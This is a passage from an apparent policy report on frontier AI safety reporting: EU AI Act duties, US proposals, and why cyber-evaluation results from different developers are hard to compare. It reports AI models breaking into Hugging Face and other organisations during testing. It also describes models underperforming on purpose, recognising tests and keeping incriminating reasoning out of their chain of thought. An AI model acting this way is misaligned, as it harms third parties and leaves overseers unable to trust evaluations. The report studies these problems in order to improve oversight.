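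Ziosi and colleagues offer the best defence of SB 53's light approach. Acting too early could lock in rules that don't work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. They see the law's "trust but verify" approach as a way to gather the evidence needed for better rules. Some of the people who worked on the report have since taken jobs close to its subject. One of its writers is now at the Office of Emergency Services and another is at Anthropic, while Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI.

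The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports their argument. Critics could challenge OpenAI because it had published its rating, its test results and the awkward note about its own wording. Legislators now know that a framework can be ambiguous on a crucial point and that nobody is responsible for resolving the ambiguity before a model's release. The argument is weaker for the summer incident, where the law produced no report and the evidence came from the victim, OpenAI's disclosures and researchers whose access OpenAI controlled. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California still needs to ensure companies report enough about serious incidents and needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

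## Reporting to a regulator instead of the public

California requires developers to publish their main safety documents, and the state receives only summaries about internal use confidentially. In the European Union, by contrast, the fullest report on a model goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the public may see only a summary. The AI Office can therefore learn information that no company would publish, but outsiders have to trust it to read the reports well and act on them.

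### Notice of a large model

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with at least 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", a category that the European Commission says covers the most advanced models of their time. *Article 52* of the Act currently requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it.

Developers usually know well in advance that a model will cross the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that large training runs take planning and that companies set aside the computing power beforehand. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, reserves enough for a 90-day run of 3 × 10^25 operations. At a steady rate, the model crosses the threshold on day 30, but Larkfield already knew this would happen when it reserved the computing power, so the notice could fall due before training begins. Like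 clinical trial registration, the notice is triggered before anyone has seen a result. It only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so it need not include anything about safety.

A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, cites a May 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that three models it tracked had used more than 10^26 operations, California's threshold, and that about fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26.

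### What the AI Office receives

The Act describes the developer's next duties only broadly. The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety and security chapter. The dates below come from the Act and from the copy of the Code on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Event | What the developer sends | When |
|---|---|---|
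| A model reaches 10^25 operations, or the developer learns that it will | A notice | Within two weeks |
| The developer approves its safety framework or a revision | The full framework, without redactions | Within five business days |
| The model goes on the market | A model report, redacted only where national security law requires | By that day, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
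| The developer approves an update to the model report | The updated report | Within five business days |
| Six months pass, for the developer's most capable models | An updated report, with some exceptions | At least every six months |

The model report must contain much more than SB 53 requires. The developer must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would stop being true. It must provide all test results relevant to the risks, explain how it elicited the model's abilities, and compare the risks with safeguards on and with the model's abilities fully elicited. It must also describe its plans for developing the model over the next six months, which a company would rarely tell its competitors.

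The Code partly guards against selective disclosure by requiring at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, but five may be too few to reveal scoring errors. If a developer had scored 20% of the outputs wrongly, five samples would have a 67% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8^5). If it had scored 5% wrongly, the chance would be 23%, and the AI Office would need 59 samples to raise it to 95%. Unlike readers of a published system card, the office can ask for more samples.

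Developers must also include any available reports from outside evaluators. The Code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find suitable experts. According to CSIS, companies objected that this requirement went beyond the Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter as a whole far more demanding than current industry practice.

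The 15-day extension weakens this. A developer can use it only if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, and the developer must send the interim report without delay. That report covers the reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the risk landscape, but it need not include the test results. For up to three weeks, the AI Office can have the developer's conclusion without the evidence while people are using the model. Google took about as long to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

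### What forces an update

Under the Code, a developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Examples include further training, new tools, and letting the model use more computation while it runs. This is clearer than California's "substantially modified" standard, which left it uncertain whether Google had to publish a new report for Deep Think, its reasoning mode. Under the Code, a large jump in ability from longer reasoning is a reason to update. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

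Incidents and near misses are also reasons to revisit a report, including those involving another company's model with similar abilities. For example, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, other developers with similar models may have had reason to revisit their own reports.

The six-month update catches gradual changes that nobody thought important enough to report. A developer can skip it if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model meets the Code's test for being at least as safe as a reference model.

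### What the public sees

Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A published summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the Code sets no deadline for publishing it. If a model is similarly safe to a reference model, the developer does not have to publish a summary.

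Mistral signed the Code, but the Future of Life Institute found no published test results on severe risks for its flagship model. Mistral may have sent the AI Office a full report, or the safety chapter may not apply to that model, but the public cannot tell which. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to protection for trade secrets, which would show which models the rules cover. If the list also gave the date of each model report, the public could see whether developers had filed them without learning anything about what the models can do.

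### Who signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*, Meta refused to sign, arguing that the rules stifle innovation. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

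A company that does not sign the Code still has to obey the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must show compliance by other means, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and report those measures to the AI Office. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the office will know less about what the company is doing. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. Following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, as Samwald and colleagues note. A company can also withdraw its signature at any time.

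Signing therefore mainly makes supervision more predictable. This gives companies a reason to sign even though the Code is demanding, since those that refuse must still explain themselves.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, require developers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In early 2026, Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year, and 3% of that would be almost $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Developers can also be punished just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect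 AI models, block market access*.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the Commission's powers to test AI models. The Commission can demand a model's weights, source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the testers. It can appoint outside experts after checking, among other things, whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. METR has similar access at Anthropic, but Anthropic grants it voluntarily. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence at first sight shows a violation and a risk of serious damage.

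In practice, the European Commission prefers what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", private discussions in which it questions developers and presses them to improve. It says it will use its formal powers if these talks are not enough. Its capacity is also limited, as the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Commission can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

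### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office first used these powers after the summer's escapes. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic said a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

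In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It also wanted to know whether the attacks had hit any organisations based in the EU.

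The main legal obstacle is an exemption for research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Both sets of incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers argue that if the models involved were not yet on the market, the Act did not apply to them, however much damage they did. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

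Because of the exemption's wording, it matters which models took part. The exemption covers a model only before it goes on the market, so it would be a much weaker defence for a test of a model already on sale. This is true even if the safeguards were turned off, because the Code treats versions without safeguards as part of the same model. The exemption is harder to get around for a model that had never been released. The Commission could point out that developers must notify it of a large model before they finish training it, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean to ignore everything before release. However, the duty to notify does not require developers to test the model safely.

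The Code helps the Commission only a little. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, and it commits signatories to assessing risks throughout development, including before a model goes on the market. It also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cyberattacks, without California's requirement that someone be hurt. But the Code is a means of complying with the Act, so the Commission probably could not fine a company for breaking a provision that goes further than the Act.

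The answer also affects other developers. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing login details (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If the exemption covers such tests, the EU's rules will have a gap when developers deliberately test a model's most dangerous abilities.

### Confidential filings in US proposals

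The US government already gets some information privately. According to CSIS, an executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for companies to let the government examine models before release, and five leading developers have agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require some developers to file a confidential report every quarter on how far AI has automated their own research. The requirement would apply to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. If automation changed materially between reports, they would have to report the change within four business days of discovering it.

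The filings would rely on figures that an inspector can check, such as the share of computing power doing autonomous work and the share of that work's output that a person reviews. Developers could add their own estimates, such as the hours of human research the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. They would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not for a truthful disclosure alone.

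The two deadlines complement each other by covering both sudden and gradual changes. If Larkfield raised the share of its research computing that ran autonomously from 30% to 60% in a week, it would have to tell the government within days of discovering the change. If the share rose by two percentage points a week, Larkfield could say that no week's change was material, but the next quarterly report would still show a rise of 26 points. The plan leaves the measurement rules to the regulator, which would have to decide how large a change counts as material.

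ARI modelled these filings on the quarterly and urgent reports that American companies send to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those reports are public, and investors who might lose money check them for mistakes. ARI would keep the timetable but give up most of that scrutiny, since the public would get only summaries of the information on safety, evaluation and oversight, and an annual report combining all the companies' figures. To compensate, ARI wants government examiners to supervise each developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. It would also keep safety frameworks, model reports and regular risk reports public, so secrecy would apply mainly to the details of automated research.

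Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reported that outside evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Under ARI's plan, by contrast, an emergency order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. This difference matters for reporting because an official who had to win a case first could do little with a warning that arrived a few days before a release.

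### What a regulator sees and what outsiders can check

The best argument for confidential reporting is that companies remove the most useful evidence from what they publish. When METR's reviewers read examples that Anthropic had left out of its public risk report, they became less confident in the company's monitoring. A regulator can also demand more than companies first provide. The AI Office rejected the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered and demanded better ones, while a researcher with the same complaint could only have written about it.

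A regulator can miss things, and a company reporting in private can leave out the worst part, as Cruise's staff did when they met the DMV after the 2023 crash. Thirty-six people in Brussels can probably read the reports of a few large developers, but repeating many of the tests would take much more work.

Outsiders have caught problems that officials had not raised publicly. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on documents that OpenAI had published. If OpenAI's reasoning had appeared only in a confidential report, the AI Office might have objected, or it might have settled the matter privately, and nobody else would have known about the dispute. Public criteria also protect companies from arbitrary decisions. ARI says that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria", so developers and the public cannot judge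 whether those decisions are right.

The EU's enforcement powers are only four months old, so the best evidence on reporting to a regulator instead of the public comes from medicine. The FDA's files gave it an accurate picture of the antidepressant trials that Turner and colleagues studied, but prescribing doctors had only the journal articles, which made the drugs look better. Outside researchers discovered the exaggeration because they could compare the articles with the FDA's files.

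A similar comparison for AI could wait until a model's details no longer helped competitors or attackers. The Code already requires developers to keep their documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, but does not guarantee that anyone outside the AI Office will ever read it.

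## Why safety results from different AI developers are hard to compare

In September and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a safety report on a new leading model, and each report covered cyberattacks. Readers could not tell from these reports which model was the most dangerous, because each company chose its own tests and judged the results by its own criteria.

### Three reports on cyberattack

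OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic concluded in its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the two models had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it had released. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the company's critical capability level. Google's previous flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had reached the lower alert threshold but not the critical level, according to an extract from its model card on ConductAtlas.

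| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | Yes, all from the same autumn |
| Tests | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, attacks on hardened software, an outside company's tests | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 | Its own assessment and outside tests | Partly, since OpenAI and Anthropic share two tests |
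| Yardstick | The Critical level in its framework | Its own earlier models | Its critical capability level | No |
| Conclusion | Critical level reached | Strongest it has released | For Gemini 3.1 Pro, alert threshold reached but not the critical level | No |

The two shared tests offer the best chance of a direct comparison. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed its own Claude Opus 5 on both. But companies can run the same test with different tools, time limits and numbers of attempts, any of which can change the score.

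Even two testers of the same model can seem to disagree. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours, using a previously unknown flaw. Irregular, the outside security company, also tested the model but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be true, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning and the targets were different. OpenAI withheld the names and configurations of its targets to protect systems that might still be vulnerable, so readers cannot check how similar they were to Irregular's.

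### How many attempts count

OpenAI's February report on GPT-5.3-Codex describes its methods in unusual detail, and even the scores within it measure different things. For its professional-level hacking puzzles, OpenAI gave the model a Linux computer with common hacking tools, ran each puzzle 16 times and reported the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. For CVE-Bench, a public test of breaking into web applications, it ran each task three times and reported the average success rate per attempt.

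If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a task one time in five scores 20% on a single attempt. If it gets ten attempts and needs only one success, it scores about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, and a competitor have equally capable models, and both say that a model crosses their cyber threshold if it scores 50%. Larkfield counts single attempts and reports that its model is well below the threshold. The competitor counts the best of ten attempts and reports that its model has crossed the threshold.

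Readers can't use the formula to convert one company's average into the other's, because the result depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. Take two invented models that each score 20% on single attempts at a 20-task test. One has a 20% chance of solving each task, so with ten attempts per task it would solve about 18. The other always solves the same four tasks and never solves the rest, so it would still solve only four.

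Irregular reported both kinds of score for its ten long attack scenarios. GPT-6 Astra solved nine at least once and had an average success rate of 59%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved six at least once and averaged 27%. The newer model therefore scored 1.5 times as high on the lenient measure, scenarios solved at least once, and more than twice as high on the strict one, average success rate.

The better count depends on the attacker. A criminal who can retry without being noticed needs only one success, so the best of ten is more realistic. If a failed attempt would alert the target, the single-attempt rate matters more. OpenAI chose single attempts for CVE-Bench partly because defenders can look for repeated attempts. Both choices are defensible, but a company that chooses after seeing the results can pick the more convenient one. Medical editors wanted researchers to name their main outcome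 in advance for the same reason.

### The uncertainty in a test of 20 tasks

A model that solves 4 of 20 tasks scores 20%, but those tasks are only a sample of all the attacks someone might try. If they are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 42%. A competitor's model that solved 8 of the 20 would have twice the score, but the difference could easily be luck.

A small test also makes a threshold unreliable. Suppose the threshold is 10 tasks out of 20, and a model would solve 45% of all tasks of this kind. It should fall below the threshold, but it has a 41% chance of solving at least 10 of the 20. Repeating the same tasks would measure the model's performance on them more precisely, but would not show whether they were typical. To measure that 45% to within about five percentage points, the company would need around 380 tasks.

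On Irregular's largest test, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%), a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Leaving tasks out of a benchmark can change a model's score, much as a car's disengagement rate in California depended on the roads it drove. OpenAI ran only 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks on GPT-5.3-Codex, because it had trouble running the other six on its systems. The model scored 90%. On all 40, it could have scored from about 77%, if it had failed the six missing tasks, to about 92%, if it had solved them all. OpenAI disclosed the omission, so readers can calculate this range themselves.

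Human baselines make scores easier to interpret, but companies do not always have them. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, the median expert scored 42%. For the hacking puzzles, an in-house expert instead judged which ones required professional skill, and another company's expert might have judged them differently.

### Which version of the model

Companies can offer the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If Fable fails a hacking test, its safeguards may have stopped it, so a failure by Mythos is better evidence that the model lacks the ability.

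Safeguards can also change during testing. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that an early variant without OpenAI's separate biological filters rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all such requests. The variants with the public product's full safeguards had refused them throughout. SecureBio could therefore have rated the model's own refusals as very weak or perfect, depending on when it tested and which variant it had.

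Scores also depend on how developers count refusals. On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, which made it look less capable than it was. GPT-5.2-Codex did so 0.1% of the time. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they don't hide an ability. A model that refuses 30% of questions and gets 70% of the others right would score 49% if refusals count as failures and 79% if they count as successes.

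### Elicitation

A test for dangerous abilities measures the minimum a model can do. A model that breaks into a network has that ability, however much help the testers gave it, but a model that fails might succeed with better tools or more time. A company that puts little effort into elicitation, or drawing out a model's full abilities, therefore gets a lower minimum, which makes its model look safer.

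The tools and information a model receives can make a large difference to its score. When OpenAI ran CVE-Bench on GPT-5.3-Codex, it gave the model a general description of the task and no access to the application's source code. The benchmark also has a version in which testers describe the flaw to be exploited, which should be easier. A company could report a "CVE-Bench score" from either version.

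Further training can raise a score too. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, about six points more than Astra. Only the specialised version would have crossed a 45% threshold. Someone who stole the general model could do similar training, so testing that version alone might understate the danger.

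A model can perform worse with more computing effort, which makes good elicitation hard to standardise. Anthropic said in a correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 that the model had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "high" effort rather than "max". Testers who assumed that the highest setting was best would have underestimated the model.

Cost matters because it limits how often an attacker can try. Irregular estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text. If testers give each model the same number of attempts, the scores don't reflect this advantage. If they give each model the same budget, the cheaper one gets more attempts. Either rule is valid, but a company has to say which one it used.

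### Models that recognise a test

Good tools don't help if a model recognises that it is being tested and holds back. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but deliberately fails a third of those because it recognises them as tests. It scores 40%, and a company with a threshold of 50% would conclude that the model had not reached it. In a test of behaviour, such as whether the model respects limits on what it may access, a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use.

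OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests undetected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. This does not show that the model does so of its own accord, but it makes a low score with no sign of cheating weaker evidence than it used to be.

Companies check whether a model recognises that it is being tested partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI counts how often a model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded or monitored, and calls this verbalised metagaming. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the section on metagaming to stress that the measure covers only what the model writes down, and removed a chart comparing models.

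That caution was justified, because OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. A model that writes less about being tested might notice tests less often, or it might notice them and not write that down. Comparisons between companies are even harder, because their models may differ in how much of their reasoning they write down.

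The other two companies also treat the problem as open. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and listed this as a limitation of its analysis. Google discusses test recognition and deliberate underperformance in its report on Gemini 4 Argon, as part of the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### How consistently companies describe their tests

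Most research on consistency has measured what companies promise in their safety frameworks, which is easier to score than how they test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

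A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve companies would have scored 54% overall. It would have scored only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting measurable thresholds and was the lowest of the four areas. Companies could improve their governance a good deal by copying one another, but this would improve their thresholds less. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

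The scores are harsh because they compare a young field with industries that have managed risk for decades, as Stelling and colleagues partly acknowledge. The researchers also scored only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company with a vague framework could still run excellent tests and describe them well.

There is less evidence on the tests themselves. The Future of Life Institute's index records only whether a company has published results in each area of risk, so two companies can both be recorded as having published cyber results even if they have no test in common. Some of the frameworks that METR compared do not address elicitation, so readers cannot learn from them what elicitation the company intends to do.

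### A minimum standard for reports

OpenAI has asked the US government to require more uniform reporting. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal law that would require companies to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports describing how they evaluate severe risks, apply safeguards and decide on deployment. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) considers these reports the part of the blueprint that Congress could enact soonest, because SB 53, the EU's Code and companies' existing reports already provide templates.

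Khan's main criticism is that OpenAI's blueprint names the report but leaves out the details that would make reports from different companies comparable. A law would have to specify which fields a report must contain, how detailed they must be, when it is due and where the company files it. The blueprint would also let companies redact trade secrets and security information, categories that Khan thinks could cover almost anything. Its yearly audit would check whether a company followed its own framework, not whether its report was complete. Khan would have companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator and have someone rule on disputed redactions.

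For a cyber test, the essential fields would fit on a page:

- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on
- the tools, information, time and money the model had
- the number of tasks, including any left out, and how the company chose them
- the number of successes and attempts on each task
- the treatment of refusals and suspected cheating
- the threshold, and any human baseline

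The fourth item, the number of successes and attempts for each task, would be the most useful. Readers could use it to calculate both the single-attempt rate and the best-of-ten rate, so Larkfield's results and its competitor's would no longer appear to conflict. A company could publish these numbers without describing the tasks, so they would give an attacker little help.

Even if developers all reported the same fields, they would not have a common threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, explains that the security landscape keeps changing as people find new flaws and fix old ones, and that an ability considered advanced today may later become a routine part of defence. The industry has an interest in flexible thresholds, but the difficulty is real. If a company tests every model against the same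 old version of a browser, it can compare the scores over time, but they become less and less useful for judging the danger to people using the current version.

### Common tests and saturation

Shared tests would fix part of the problem, but leading models soon solve almost every task in them, and a test can't rank models that all score close to 100%. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview saturated nearly all existing cybersecurity benchmarks.

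The UK's AI Security Institute built a much harder test, called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a simulated company network whose design had gone through a security review, with no deliberately planted way in. The institute tested three OpenAI models on it with cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", Shanklin reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

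Zero Energy clearly distinguished the two newer models from the older one, but it cannot distinguish the newer models from each other. Twelve successes in twelve runs show with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above about 78%, and for eleven successes in eleven runs the lower bound is about 76%.

Saturation is a smaller problem for a milestone trigger than for a ranking. If developers use a test to decide whether a model needs strong safeguards, a perfect score is enough to decide, even if another model also has one. Developers need harder tests mainly to tell when a model reaches the next threshold.

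The other objection to a fixed test is that companies will train their models for it. They have little reason to train for a higher score on dangerous abilities, but more reason to train a model to refuse the kinds of request that appear in the test. When OpenAI gave SecureBio a variant that refused every request, it may have fixed the general weakness or only the behaviour SecureBio had reported. Testers could find out which by trying new requests. OpenAI does something similar in its own tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Half of these prompts come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use to produce training data.

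Testers can therefore keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly. If they also run older models on each new set, as the institute did with GPT-5.6 Sol, they can connect the new scores to the old ones. But outsiders can't check secret tasks for mistakes, which do occur. For example, OpenAI stopped using one test of AI research skills after finding that some of the problems couldn't be solved under the test conditions.

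### Government tests on several companies' models

A government institute has no product to sell, and it can keep its tasks secret while giving every company's model the same tools, time and number of attempts. The Zero Energy results show how useful such testing is, but all three models came from OpenAI, so the results don't show whether Claude Mythos 5.2 or Gemini 4 Argon could break into the same network.

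OpenAI's blueprint would make testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compulsory before release. The center could not block a model, and a company could release its model if the center missed a deadline. Khan points out that this makes the requirement only as strong as the center's staffing. The center would also develop its methods with the companies whose models it tests. Khan suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, the government could do the testing itself, which might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

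A comparison is most useful before people start relying on a model. The institute published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and almost three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio gave OpenAI its final report four days before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra but published its findings 15 days after the release. An institute could shorten the delay by preparing a common test in advance and running it on every new model as soon as a company provided access. Companies would have to supply the version they planned to sell, to test what a customer could do with it, and a version with safeguards off, to test what someone who stole the model could do.

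## What publishing safety results does to competing developers

Supporters of public safety reporting expect competition to help, because careful developers will want credit and careless ones will look bad. Economists have studied this idea since the late 1970s, mostly for ordinary products. In their models, competition can push companies to reveal what they know, but a duty to reveal it can also discourage them from finding out.

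### Why silence should count as bad news

The hopeful answer is that companies will disclose the quality of their products without a law requiring it. This is the unravelling argument, which the economists Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) surveys the research that followed. The argument assumes that companies know how good their products are, buyers do not, and any company can prove its quality for free. The company with the best product discloses first, to separate itself from the rest. Buyers then think less of the companies that stayed silent, so the second best discloses too, and so on. In the end only the worst company has nothing to gain from disclosing, and buyers can infer its quality from its silence.

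Suppose AI developers have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the safety they expect. If every developer is silent, buyers expect 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 gains by publishing. Once they publish, the silent developers average 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too, and the silent group keeps shrinking towards zero.

Now suppose that disclosure costs an amount c, because it takes staff time and gives useful information to rivals. If every developer below some score t stays silent, buyers pay each of them the group's average, t/2. A developer exactly at t is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so:

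t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

With c = 0.2, the 40% of developers with safety scores below 0.4 do not disclose. Buyers pay each of them 0.2, so a developer with a score of 0.05 gets four times what its safety is worth to buyers. If c reaches 0.5, no developer discloses.

It doesn't follow that a law should make the other 40% disclose. Dranove and Jin cite a result by Jovanovic that mandatory disclosure is wasteful if cost is the only reason for silence. In this example, each silent developer would spend 0.2, and the only effect would be to move money from the less safe of them to the safer. But this assumes that only buyers benefit from the information. A report on a model's ability to help with a cyberattack is also useful to possible victims, who may never have bought anything from the developer.

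Unravelling is also weaker when most of the harm would fall on people other than the buyers. If buyers therefore pay only half as much for safety, the condition becomes t/2 − c = t/4. With c still at 0.2, the cut-off rises to 0.8 and 80% of developers stay silent.

### Other reasons for silence

Buyers may also be unable to tell whether a silent developer is hiding bad results or has no results. Suppose that disclosure is free again, but a quarter of developers have never tested their models. Buyers pay every silent developer one third, the average for the silent group, so tested developers with scores below one third stay silent. Half of all developers then publish nothing, and half of those are hiding their results.

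Dranove and Jin list several other assumptions behind unravelling, and most of them fit AI badly. Quality has to lie on a single scale that buyers understand, but AI developers use different tests and thresholds. Buyers also have to notice when a seller discloses nothing and draw the right conclusion from it. Restaurants did not usually display their hygiene reports until regulators made them, although customers could have treated a missing report as a warning.

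Sometimes every company in an industry prefers not to publish safety results, even good ones. A cigarette maker with a slightly less harmful product had little reason to advertise it, because doing so would have reminded smokers that all cigarettes are harmful. Similarly, a developer that publishes evidence that its model is slightly less likely to help someone build a weapon reminds customers that AI models might help with this at all. A company with good results may also worry that people will expect it to publish next year's, which could be worse.

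Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index had published no results on severe risks for their flagship models. This suggests that buyers do not assume the worst when a company publishes nothing, because if they did, so many companies would probably not stay silent.

### When a duty to report discourages testing

A law that requires companies to publish what they know can discourage them from learning more. Dranove and Jin trace this argument to Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) and give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose everything it found.

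The safety scores show how this works. Suppose that a test costs 0.1 and outsiders can't see whether a developer has run it.

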